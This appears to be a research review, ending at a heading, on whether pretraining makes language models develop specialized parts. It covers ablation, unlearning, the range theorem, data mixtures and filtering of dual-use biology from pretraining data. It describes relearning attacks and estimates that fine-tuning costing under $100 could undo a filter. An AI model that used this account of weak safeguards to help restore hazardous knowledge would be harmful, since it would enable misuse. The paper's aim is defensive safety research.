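# Does Pretraining on Web Text Make Language Models Develop Specialized Parts?

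## What is functional specialization, and what is thought to produce it?

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Functional specialization means that one part of the network matters for one function and little for others. Neuroscientists apply the same idea to the brain, where damage to a particular region can take away a person's ability to recognize faces but leave most other vision intact. In language models, specialization matters in practice because of hazardous knowledge. If a model's knowledge of virology or of writing software exploits sat in a separate part, a developer could delete or lock that part and keep the rest. If it depends on the same parts as ordinary biology and programming, removing one damages the other, a situation researchers call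 entanglement.

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining. Developers gather a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training loss is high when the token that actually follows had a low probability. Gradient descent, the training algorithm, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. Developers don't assign subjects to parts of the network in this procedure, but predicting the next token can require many abilities. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, give the example of predicting a word near the end of a detective novel, which can require grammar, deduction,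 an understanding of the suspects' motives and some knowledge of the physics of bullets.

### The parts that could specialize

Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. A unit is any component of the stack that an experimenter can switch off on its own. Ablation means switching off a unit to see which functions get worse.

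The smallest unit of interest is the neuron. In each layer, a feed-forward block multiplies the token's vector *h* by a weight matrix *W* and applies a simple nonlinear function *f* to each resulting number. Neuron *j* is the *j*-th of these numbers, with activation *a_j* = *f*(*hW*)_*j*. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses this definition and ablates a neuron by setting *a_j* to zero at nearly every token position while leaving all other neurons as they were. An attention head is a larger unit that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. A layer typically has dozens of heads.

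Some models also use a mixture of experts, in which a layer holds many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This lets the model hold more parameters without doing more computation per token. Different experts could plausibly handle different subjects, but Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, caution that a boundary in the architecture does not guarantee that the part inside it has a meaningful role. A network can consist of modules and still spread the same information redundantly across all of them. Developers can also add their own module to a network and try to steer chosen material into it.

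### Three tests of specialization

Claims that a unit is "for" something rest on three different kinds of evidence. Selectivity means that the unit responds more to one domain (a body of text that shares a subject or kind of skill, such as virology papers or Python code) than to others. Causal effect means that ablating the unit hurts one function and spares the rest. Removability, the most demanding test, requires that the function disappear with the unit and that restoring it take about as much training as teaching it to a model that had never learned it.

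An invented example shows how selectivity and causal effect come apart. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 3.0 on virology papers and 1.0 on Python code. A common index of selectivity divides the difference by the sum, which gives 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a researcher might well label the neuron a virology neuron. Ablation then produces these scores:

| | Virology questions correct | Python questions correct |
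|---|---|---|
| Neuron on | 80% | 70% |
| Neuron off | 74% | 64% |

Both scores fall by six points, so the neuron matters, but no more for virology than for code. It may help join the pieces of long technical words, which are common in virology papers and also appear as variable names in programs. If the virology score had fallen 20 points to 60% and the code score 1 point to 69%, there would have been some evidence for the label. Even then, the virology questions might just be more sensitive to any damage to the network. Neuroscientists guard against this by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs function A but not B, and damage to another region impairs B but not A.

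Real networks sometimes behave like the invented neuron. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and compared two that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and judging which of two overlapping stimuli is stronger. In networks with the softplus activation function, a measure of each unit's activity marked 74% of units as specialized for one task, and ablating them produced a clear double dissociation, with a score of 0.59. In networks with the tanh activation function, the same measure marked 30% of units as specialized, but ablating them gave a score of 0.00 because the collateral damage far outweighed the selective effect.

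Saha and colleagues then found that the tanh networks do separate the two functions, but across combinations of neurons. Rotating the space of activity before ablating raised the score to 0.37, and a more flexible linear transformation raised it to 0.47. A network can therefore keep two functions separate even if no neuron belongs to only one of them. This helps little with deleting a function by deleting neurons, since the separate directions run through neurons that both functions use.

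Similarly, in image classifiers, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that how strongly a neuron preferred one class of image had little relation to the accuracy lost by ablating it. Even for the worst-hit class, the correlation was only about 0.22 in size. Instead of ablating neurons, Leavitt and Morcos, in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), added a term to the training loss that raises or lowers selectivity. Networks needed little of it, and some improved with less. Results for language are more mixed. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) also cites work in which ablating units selective for linguistic features did more harm than ablating less selective ones. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compares two ways of ranking neurons in 17 language models, by how strongly they fire for a language and by how much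 changing them changes the loss, and finds that the rankings differ. With the loss-based ranking, ablating the "Chinese" neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but results for the "English" neurons were not as consistent.

The causal test can also give strong evidence of specialization. In six large models, Han and colleagues located the 0.1% of neurons most important for each of 46 tasks and replaced their activations with values from a slightly different problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks of the same kind and 2.5 points on tasks of a different kind. The four kinds were language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, which differ from one another far more than virology differs from the rest of biology.

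Removability needs its own test because a model can stop showing knowledge that it still has. The evidence comes mainly from unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model by further training or editing. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) describes a typical relearning attack, in which a model unlearns 10% of the dataset, then trains briefly on a random tenth of the unlearned material, and the experimenters measure how much of the rest returns. They compare the result with a model trained only on the retained data. This comparison matters because fast relearning alone doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there. A model that knows general biology well will learn virology quickly even if it has never seen the subject.

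Unlearned models often regain the removed knowledge when they are retrained. In a controlled experiment in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), an edited model recovered a planted secret after one training step, while the unedited model needed two. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that, for three models, the methods that looked best before retraining allowed the most recovery after it. But recovery can also come from repairing general damage. One method in that paper had damaged a model so badly that its general accuracy was 26%. Retraining raised general accuracy to 55% and accuracy on the removed subject by 17 points, which was more a repair of the whole model than a return of particular knowledge. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers one reason why removal is so shallow, based on small networks whose workings researchers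 can read directly. It finds that training on unrelated material can bring erased content back because it moves the weights almost exactly backwards along the path of the erasure.

### Three conditions from small networks

Explanations for specialization come largely from small networks and models of the brain, where researchers can change one factor at a time. This work suggests three conditions that produce specialization, each of which has to be reinterpreted before it applies to a language model.

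For separate parts to form, the subtasks have to vary independently. Consider a network that must report both the colour and the direction of a cloud of moving dots. If every colour occurs with every direction, knowing one doesn't help with the other, and separate parts can do the two jobs without interfering with each other. If red dots always moved left, a shared part would serve for both. The range theorem, a result about simple networks, specifies exactly which combinations must occur. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognize both faces and objects, and two largely distinct subnetworks formed, one for each, without anyone designing the division. For a language model, the condition would mean that the demands of virology text vary independently of those of general biology, statistics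 and scientific English.

Specialization is also thought to require a scarce resource. In a brain, the obvious candidate is energy, since neural activity uses roughly 20% of the body's energy and using only a small, dedicated set of cells for each task saves some of it. Han and colleagues note that this cannot be the reason in a transformer, because its training loss does not penalize active neurons. They suggest that the cause is instead interference, where an update that improves one computation tends to disturb others that use the same neurons, but their experiments do not test this. Other work limits the connections between parts of a network. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2021) found that structural separation guarantees specialized function only at extreme levels.

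In a language model, the resources likely to be scarce are parameters and dimensions in the token vectors. Researchers use the term "capacity pressure" when the training text contains more to learn than the network can store or represent. A shortage does not necessarily favour separate parts, because a network with too few dimensions can also use superposition, representing more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The features then share neurons, so ablating one neuron disturbs several features at once.

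The remaining condition is that training must change the network's internal features, which does not always happen. In the lazy regime, a network's outputs improve while its weights and internal features stay close to their random starting values, so the network remains near a linear approximation of its initial state (*From Lazy to Rich*, 2024). In the rich, or feature-learning, regime, the internal features change substantially. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) illustrates the difference with a task in which a stimulus combines two features, such as motion and colour, and a context signal indicates which one to report. Lazy training adjusts only the final readout and leaves the internal mixture of features unchanged. Rich training shrinks the group of neurons irrelevant to the task, and the two relevant groups can become purely selective.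 Brain recordings contain signs of both patterns, according to *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022). A language model meets the condition only if pretraining moves its features well away from their random starting values, which depends on how its developers scale the initial weights and the learning rates.

Feature learning need not produce clean divisions, though. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) analysed networks with ReLU activations, a common type that sets negative values to zero, as they learned the properties of objects in three contexts. One block of properties held in every context, and each of the others held in only one. The networks formed overlapping groups of neurons rather than the obvious solution of one module per context. Each context-specific group was active in two of the three contexts, and other groups cancelled the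 resulting errors. Reusing neurons in this way lowered the loss fastest, and adding contexts or layers increased this reuse.

### What it took to make simple modules specialize

In an earlier paper, *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, the same group (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) studied the question more directly by building modules by hand and testing whether each would take up its intended job. In their toy task, an agent must reach one of eight objects. The input describes the object by three two-valued features (size, shape, colour) and gives its position, which uniquely identifies it. The output consists of left and right turns, which follow from the features, and a memorized routine unique to each object.

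A network can therefore derive the turns from either the features or the labels. If it uses only the features, it has just three things to learn, and a random sample of four objects has a 91% chance of being enough to determine the rule. If it relies on the labels, it has to see all eight objects. Jarvis and colleagues counted the mapping from features to turns as properly learned, or "systematic", only if the labels contributed nothing to it.

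They used linear networks with one hidden layer and small initial weights. These do learn features, and their training has an exact mathematical solution at every step. Three designs went through the analysis:

| Design | What each module connects | Do the turns depend on features alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | All inputs to all outputs through one hidden layer | No |
| Split by output | All inputs to the turns; all inputs to the routines | No |
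| Fully split | Features to turns; labels to routines | Yes |

The failures follow from the formulas. Let *n* be the number of two-valued features, *k* the number of copies of the label in the input and *r* the label's strength. The ratio of the strength of the unwanted path (label to turns) to that of the wanted path (features to turns) is *r*√(*k*/2ⁿ). This expression does not include training time, so the two paths grow in proportion throughout training. For the dataset that Jarvis and colleagues plot, with *n* = 3, *k* = 3 and *r* = 1, the unwanted path is about 0.61 times as strong as the wanted one. The ratio is the same in the dense network and in the network split by output, and it reaches zero only when the module receives no label. Mixing even some of the memorized routines into the module for the turns brought back the behaviour of the dense network. Four alternatives to gradient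 descent changed the speed of learning but had no other important effect.

A more realistic experiment gave a milder result. The group trained image networks on pictures of three handwritten digits, with one set of labels for the separate digits and another for the whole number from 0 to 999. In a network with shared layers, digit reading generalized well to new pictures at first but deteriorated as the network memorized whole numbers. A network with two parallel branches, each with half the filters, kept the error on separate digits near zero. Here a split on the output side was enough, perhaps because the picture contained no ready-made label for a module to rely on.

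These results are evidence against treating the three conditions as sufficient for specialization. The linear networks changed their internal features, and the split designs gave each task its own part of the network, but one consistent correlation between label and features still spoiled the division. The designers had to know the right division beforehand to prevent this. Jarvis and colleagues extend the point to photographs, where a module meant to detect red will not specialize in red if many of its training images also show a Ferrari logo. Web text is full of such correlations, since a paper on a virus also contains cell biology, statistics and the conventions of scientific prose. Jarvis and colleagues leave open how a network could find the right division by itself.

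## Does web text contain domains that vary independently of one another?

Correlation between variables doesn't always spoil specialization as it did in Jarvis and colleagues' task. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) proved a range theorem that identifies exactly which correlations are harmful in a simple kind of network. In such a network, two variables can be strongly correlated and still get separate neurons if every combination of their extreme values appears in the data.

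### The range theorem

The network in the theorem is a linear autoencoder, which turns a few input numbers into neural activity and then reconstructs the numbers from that activity. Each input number, or source, describes one property of an example, such as the position of an object. With *s* for the list of sources and *z* for the list of neural activities, the assumptions are as follows:

- Encoding and reconstruction are linear: *z* = *W*ᵢₙ*s* + *b*ᵢₙ and *s* = *W*ₒᵤₜ*z* + *b*ₒᵤₜ, where each *W* is a set of weights and each *b* a set of constant offsets.
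- The reconstruction is exact.
- No activity falls below zero, as with the firing rate of a real neuron.
- There are more neurons than sources.
- The network uses as little energy as possible. Energy is the average of ‖*z*‖² over the data plus λ(‖*W*ᵢₙ‖² + ‖*W*ₒᵤₜ‖²), where λ sets the price of large weights.

A representation is modular if each neuron depends on at most one source. Dorrell and colleagues show that the lowest-energy representation is modular if, for every pair of sources *j* and *k*,

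min( *s_j* | *s_k* at its minimum or maximum ) = min( *s_j* ).

In other words, source *j* can still reach its lowest value when source *k* is at an extreme. Each source is oriented so that its minimum is at least as close to its mean as its maximum is. The condition holds if the data fill every corner of the joint range, no matter how unevenly the examples are spread among the corners.

The constant offsets are the reason. A neuron that responds to the sum of two uncorrelated sources can't have negative activity, so it needs an offset large enough to cover the lowest value of the sum. If both sources can be at their lowest together, that offset is *b*₁ + *b*₂, where *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the offsets that two separate neurons would need. Separate neurons then use less energy, because *b*₁² + *b*₂² is less than (*b*₁ + *b*₂)². If the two sources are never at their lowest together, a smaller offset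 is enough, and the shared neuron can use less energy than two separate ones.

Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single corner point changed the best representation from modular to mixed. They also trained nonlinear networks on images with one lit pixel to report the pixel's region and its position within that region. When they removed corner combinations of these two variables, the same neurons encoded both. Correlations of equal strength that left the corners filled caused much less mixing.

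### French, biology and virology

To apply the theorem to text, suppose that each passage either does or does not require a given kind of knowledge, scored 1 or 0. Two pairs of domains then look quite different:

| Which knowledge the passage requires | A = French, B = biology | A = virology, B = general biology |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | An English recipe | A recipe |
| B only | An English biology textbook | A page on photosynthesis |
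| Both | A French biology textbook | A paper on how viruses copy themselves |
| A only | A French football report | Hardly anything |

Web text contains all four combinations of French and biology (both, either one alone, and neither), so the two would get separate neurons even if French pages discussed biology unusually often. Virology hardly ever occurs without general biology, so that pair lacks one of the four combinations.

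An empty corner doesn't settle the matter, because the corner condition guarantees modularity but is not necessary for it. The full theorem gives a condition that is both. The best representation is modular exactly when, for every list of weights *w* that a neuron might put on the sources (leaving aside lists with only one non-zero weight, which are already modular),

(min *w*·*s̄*)² + Σ *w_j w_k* ⟨*s̄_j s̄_k*⟩ > Σ (*w_j* min *s̄_j*)².

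Here *s̄* is a source minus its mean, the angle brackets denote an average over the data, and the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different sources. If even one *w* violates the inequality, the best representation is at least partly mixed.

Let *p* be the share of passages that require general biology and *q* the share that also require virology, with both shares less than half. If each passage is written as (biology, virology), the data consist of three points: (0, 0) with share 1 − *p*, (1, 0) with share *p* − *q*, and (1, 1) with share *q*. Consider a neuron with weights *w* = (1, −1), which biology switches on and virology switches off.

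1. The difference between the sources is never below 0 and has mean *p* − *q*. After subtracting the mean, its minimum is −(*p* − *q*), whose square is *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*².
2. The covariance of the two sources is *q* − *pq*. It enters twice with a minus sign, which contributes −2*q* + 2*pq*.
3. The left side is therefore *p*² + *q*² − 2*q*, and the right side is *p*² + *q*².

The left side is 2*q* less than the right side, or twice virology's share of passages, so the condition fails whenever the data contains any virology. If 10% of passages require biology and 1% require virology, the left side is −0.0099 and the right side is 0.0101.

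In a modular network, a virology passage activates both the virology neuron and the biology neuron. In the mixed arrangement, the second neuron instead codes "biology but not virology", so a virology passage activates only one neuron, and the network recovers "biology" by adding the two activities. This uses less energy overall when the penalty on large weights is small. It also entangles the two subjects, since ablating the virology neuron would make the network compute the wrong value for general biology on every virology passage.

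The mixing may be slight, though. Dorrell and colleagues found that the size of a violation is a good guide to how mixed the best representation is, and here the violation shrinks as virology's share does. If reconstruction must be exact, even one passage that required virology and no general biology would fill the empty corner and make the best representation modular. Exact reconstruction is unrealistic, however. Dorrell and colleagues also drew data from the four corners of a square and gave one corner a probability of only 0.01. With a heavy penalty on reconstruction errors, the network became modular. With a lighter one, it made errors on the rare corner and mixed the variables.

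This result applies to language models only by analogy. A transformer is nonlinear and is not given a list of sources. It is also unclear what should count as one example. A virology paper as a whole requires general biology, but predicting the last syllables of a virus's name may require only virology, so virology could occur without general biology in single tokens even though it does not in whole passages. Most importantly, the modularity in the theorem depends on an energy constraint that transformers lack. In the pixel task, the network separated the two variables only when Dorrell and colleagues imposed the energy and non-negativity constraints. The theorem is therefore most useful for identifying which pairs of domains might separate, and virology and general biology are a poor candidate.

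### How web pages divide by topic and format

Measurements of real corpora support part of this picture. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by topic and format. One classifier assigned each page to one of 24 topics, such as Health or Politics, and another to one of 24 formats, such as Tutorial or Academic Writing. They trained these small classifiers to imitate the labels a large language model had given to sample pages.

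Topic and format were nearly independent. The normalized mutual information between them was about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means they are independent and 1 means that each determines the other. Most individual pairs were also close to independent, with exceptions such as documentation and software development. Web text therefore covers many subjects in many styles, much as it covers biology in several languages. This kind of variation favours separate parts for what a text is about and how it is written. However, the theorem depends on the combinations at the corners, and low mutual information doesn't guarantee that every combination occurs.

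Subjects are harder to separate. Wettig and colleagues merged infrequent subjects into broader topics, so biology, physics, chemistry, mathematics and engineering all belong to Science & Technology, while medicine belongs to Health. A page about a virus could plausibly fall under either. The merged categories were still less even in size than 24 groups that a clustering algorithm produced. Documents were spread far more unevenly across websites. About 18,500 sites contributed more than 1,000 documents each, and 14.7 million contributed fewer. A narrow technical subject is a small part of a broad category, and much of its text may come from a few sources.

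The classifiers give each page exactly one topic, so their labels don't show how often a single page mixes topics. Some pages could fit two topics. Under the labelling rules, financial crime counts as Finance & Business rather than Crime & Law, and nutritional science counts as Health rather than Food & Dining. Wettig and colleagues suggest allowing several labels per page in future work.

How often subjects mix matters because two subjects that never appear in the same passage also leave a corner empty, the one where both are present. The two sides of the theorem's inequality are then equal for a neuron that responds to either subject, so the shared neuron is active exactly as often as two separate neurons would be in total. This is close to the reasoning behind superposition, in which features that rarely occur together can share neurons with little interference. A label that makes topics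 look mutually exclusive therefore does not show that a network will represent them in separate neurons.

### Do topics form clusters inside models?

*Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) hypothesized that language models' internal representations would group by domain without any labels, since texts from similar domains appear in similar contexts. It tested several models, including some that fill in hidden words and others that predict the next word. It also criticized the usual definitions of "domain" as vague. A common one treats each source of text as a domain, but sources may differ in topic, genre, style and formality all at once.

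More recently, Wettig and colleagues measured topic and format separately. They used a small embedding model to turn each document in the corpus into a vector, then grouped the vectors into 24 clusters. The clusters matched topics moderately well, with a normalized mutual information of about 0.46, but matched formats poorly, at about 0.13. Using 576 clusters changed these values by no more than 0.03.

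These clusters show that documents on similar subjects lie near each other in the model's vector space, but not that the model uses different neurons for different subjects. Virology papers could form their own cluster because they activate the same neurons as other biology papers, but at different strengths. Ablating those neurons would then damage the model's performance on biology as a whole.

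### Does text from one domain help with another?

Changing the training mixture, the proportions of different kinds of text in a corpus, can give more direct evidence of shared structure. If a larger share of mathematics lowers the loss on code, the network must be learning something from mathematics that it can use for code.

For most kinds of text, a domain's loss depends on more than its own share of the mixture. *RegMix* (2024) reports that the loss on general web pages, for example, is hard to predict from their share alone. The set of mathematics problems called DM Mathematics behaves differently. Its loss and its share form nearly a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales, possibly because its text is so unlike the rest. Later work models the interactions explicitly. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) predicts the loss on a target domain from the model's size,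 the number of training tokens and the shares of all the domains. Its formula is approximately

*L_i* = *E_i* + 1 / Σ *C_ij h_j*^γ*_ij*,

where *h_j* is the share of domain *j*, *E_i* is a loss that no change of mixture removes, and *C_ij* expresses how much text from domain *j* helps with domain *i*. With 17 domains, the formula has 595 adjustable numbers.

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, fit the same kind of data with 85 numbers by assuming a structure they call "Shared Head, Disjoint Tail". In this structure, all domains share common skills, such as basic grammar and arithmetic, while each rare skill belongs to only one domain. A model can learn only a limited number of skills, so it learns those that lower its training loss most. When one domain's share of the data rises, learning its rare skills lowers the loss more, so the model learns them in place of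 some rare skills from other domains. In this account, adding legal text can raise the loss on code even if the computations for the two never interfere.

Dai and Zheng tested their account on 64 models of one billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of 17 domains from the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. For mixtures not used in the fitting, the average error of the predicted losses was 1.53%, compared with 2.21% for the formula with 595 numbers. But their account also fit well on artificial data in which up to 40% of the rare skills were common to several domains, so the good fit doesn't show that rare skills belong to separate domains. A model tends to learn a shared skill whichever of the skill's domains has the larger share of the mixture, so changing the mixture barely affects the loss from that skill. Mixture experiments of this kind can therefore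 reveal little about the overlap that matters most for virology and general biology.

In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) instead measured transfer in existing models. They collected 52 open models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters and sorted each model's training text into eight domains, including code, mathematics, science, books and encyclopedias. They estimated how much each domain speeds up or slows down the fall in benchmark loss as the amount of text grows. For small models that could not solve the benchmark problems, they scored how well the model predicted the text of the correct answer.

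Code and mathematics both helped with programming. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the coefficient was +0.47 for code and +1.34 for mathematics, where zero would mean that a domain's text helps no more than average text. Books and encyclopedias had negative coefficients on programming benchmarks. Removing code also made additional data help much less. With the full mixture, the part of the loss that depends on the amount of data shrank in proportion to *D*^−0.45, where *D* is the number of tokens. Without code, it shrank in proportion to *D*^−0.18. Ten times as much text would therefore divide this part of the loss by about 2.8 with code and 1.5 without it.

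Hamidieh and colleagues stress that their estimates are associations. Their most informative models come from controlled experiments that removed code alone or code and mathematics together, but never mathematics alone, so the coefficient for mathematics rests on less direct comparisons. They also estimated whether pairs of domains help more together than separately, and found the largest gains for code with science and code with mathematics. Adding these pair effects raised the median share of variance explained only from 0.906 to 0.912, so the evidence for them is weak.

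To test the single-domain estimates, Hamidieh and colleagues trained small models on the mixtures that the estimates ranked best and worst for three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Model size (parameters) | Mixture predicted best | Equal mixture | Mixture predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 30 million | 1.110 | 1.268 | 1.503 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 150 million | 0.721 | 0.868 | 1.058 |
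| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 30 million | 1.779 | 1.818 | 1.935 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 150 million | 1.402 | 1.643 | 1.591 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 30 million | 1.513 | 1.451 | 1.551 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 150 million | 1.324 | 1.366 | 1.365 |

Lower numbers are better. The "best" mixture beat the "worst" one every time, by a wide margin on HumanEval. The comparisons with the equal mixture were less consistent. On IFEval, the smaller model did better with the equal mixture than with the "best" one, and on GSM8K, the larger model did better with the "worst" mixture than with the equal one. The evidence for transfer is therefore strongest for programming.

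Wettig and colleagues found similar trade-offs between subjects. They chose a mixture of topics to improve scores on two benchmarks, MMLU (broad knowledge) and HellaSwag (everyday common sense), and trained a one-billion-parameter model on it. Accuracy on a set of difficult science questions rose from 34.0% to 40.6%, but accuracy on questions about social situations fell from 49.9% to 47.8%.

Positive transfer between domains is a sign that they share structure, but we can infer little from it about where the network stores that structure. Training on mathematics could improve a model's performance on code because both use the same neurons throughout, or because both use a shared part for, say, tracking variables, while the rules of Python are stored elsewhere. Ablation could distinguish these cases, but benchmark loss cannot.

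Negative coefficients are just as ambiguous. In Hamidieh and colleagues' estimates, a negative coefficient means that a domain's text lowers the loss more slowly than average text does. An encyclopedia may teach the network little about programming without harming what it has already learned about it. When the number of tokens is fixed, adding encyclopedia text also means including less of other text. The competition for capacity that Dai and Zheng describe can also raise the loss on a domain.

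These measurements are also far too coarse for the question about hazardous knowledge. Code and mathematics transfer to each other even though every classification separates them, so virology and the rest of biology, which share vocabulary, methods and facts, probably transfer more. But Hamidieh and colleagues treat all of science as one domain, so their data provide no estimate of transfer between virology and the rest of biology.

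## Can hazardous knowledge be split into shared skills and a narrow remainder?

To measure directly how much virology a model picks up from other text, researchers can train it without any virology and then test it on the subject. Such experiments test the decomposition hypothesis that a hazardous capability consists of shared skills, which benign text also teaches, and a remainder that only the domain's own text teaches. For virology, the shared skills would include cell biology, statistics and the ability to follow a methods section. The remainder would include details such as which mutations appeared in a particular experiment. If the remainder is narrow, a developer only has to keep that part out of the model or confine it to a few units.

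### Two measures of the remainder

The performance gap compares two models of the same size, one trained on the full corpus and one on the corpus without the domain. Let *L*₀ be the loss on the domain's text before any training, *L*_without the loss of the model that never saw the domain, and *L*_with the loss of the model that did. Then

*L*₀ − *L*_with = (*L*₀ − *L*_without) + (*L*_without − *L*_with).

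The left side is everything the full model learned that helps with the domain. The first bracket on the right is the contribution of the shared skills, and the second is the remainder. Accuracy on test questions can replace loss, with random guessing as the starting point.

This equation holds whatever the numbers are, so it can't confirm the hypothesis, which further claims that the two parts can be separated in practice. The gap also depends on which text the filter counts as part of the domain. A filter that discards ordinary biology along with virology makes the remainder look too large, and one that misses virology in news articles makes it look too small.

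The other measure is how much fine-tuning (further training on chosen text) the filtered model needs before it matches the full model. Researchers express this amount in tokens, computation or money. The removability test uses the same measure.

### Keeping dual-use biology out of a language model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some with and some without text on dual-use biology, meaning biology that could be used for both medicine and weapons. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which cover knowledge that is close to dangerous information but not dangerous itself.

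The filter used a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 papers on such subjects. Its simplest version dropped every document containing two or more of the terms, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of pretraining (500 billion tokens) and 9.36% from a shorter final stage (50 billion tokens) with more specialist text. A less strict version sent the flagged documents in the final stage to a small classifier, which rejected only some of them. This version removed 4.96% of that stage's documents. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation, even in its most demanding version.

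Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology questions. They therefore discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a "cloze" test, in which they compared the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the options side by side. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

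| Filter in main stage / final stage | Multiple choice | Cloze | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list / word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list / word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier / word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering hardly changed general knowledge, but the size of the remainder depends on the test. On multiple choice, the unfiltered model scored 18.0 points above guessing and the model with the strictest filter scored 10.4 points above, so more than half of the ability survived without the domain's text, while none survived on the cloze test. A model that knows general biology well can sometimes rule out wrong options when it sees them together, and it may also exploit quirks in their wording. The unfiltered model was weak because O'Brien and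 colleagues stopped training it once it passed 50% on the original questions, so these scores are weak evidence about the remainder in a model that knows the subject well.

The filter also removed far more than hazardous text. It removed about one document in twelve, and O'Brien and colleagues say they preferred to filter too much rather than too little. Some of the gap must come from ordinary biology text that used words on the list.

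To measure relearning, they fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. These papers include the ones used to write the questions, which makes them nearly ideal material for an attacker. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal activity on hazardous text. Its effect quickly wore off even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia articles, whereas the filtered models learned nothing about the hazardous subjects from the same articles. This would be expected if circuit breaking hides knowledge that filtered models never acquire.

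The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the text used in pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat this as roughly the amount needed to undo the filter, and estimate that the computing time would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had already argued that obtaining the text may be the real bottleneck, because the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

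The best evidence in this experiment that hazardous knowledge can be split this way comes from an open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions, each based on a paper's abstract, that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract at hand. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. They could use facts about the subject that they had never learned, so the filter seems to have removed facts rather than the ability to read biology. But the questions were easy with the abstract available, and a task that requires planning over many steps might give a different result.

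### Filtering single tokens

A document filter keeps or removes whole pages, even when only two sentences on a page are hazardous. Language models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from stray phrases in its English training pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to learn anything truly dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous domain and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve.

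A classifier labelled each token of an educational web corpus as medical or not. One version of the filter left medical tokens visible but gave the model no training signal for predicting them. The other, token removal, also replaced them with a placeholder. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the performance gap as the filtered model's training computation divided by the amount an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, this ratio was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. Loss falls slowly as computation grows, so a computation ratio of 7,000 corresponds to a much smaller ratio in loss. Still, the comparison shows how much of the domain a document filter leaves in the training data, and hence how far it can understate the remainder.

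The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. Their biology scores fell slightly, while their scores on other sciences and the humanities did not fall. Medicine and biology therefore overlap, but not enough for filtering to do much damage outside medicine. When asked medical questions, the models could produce medical words but did not use them correctly. For example, one answered that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria".

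Rathi and Radford also found that a simple classifier using a filtered model's internal activity could distinguish medical from non-medical tokens nearly as well as one using an unfiltered model's. It did much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models evidently still represented the rough boundary of medicine, which they could have learned from the surrounding text, but not the distinctions within it.

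Document filtering resisted relearning less well in Rathi and Radford's tests than in *Deep Ignorance*. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model needed 13 times fewer tokens to recover than the model trained with token removal, but only 1.5 times fewer than the one trained with document filtering. The two papers' results could differ because of model size, protection methods or domain. Medicine appears on many kinds of web page, so a document filter probably misses more of it than of the specialist papers behind the biothreat questions.

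### What happens as models grow: proteins

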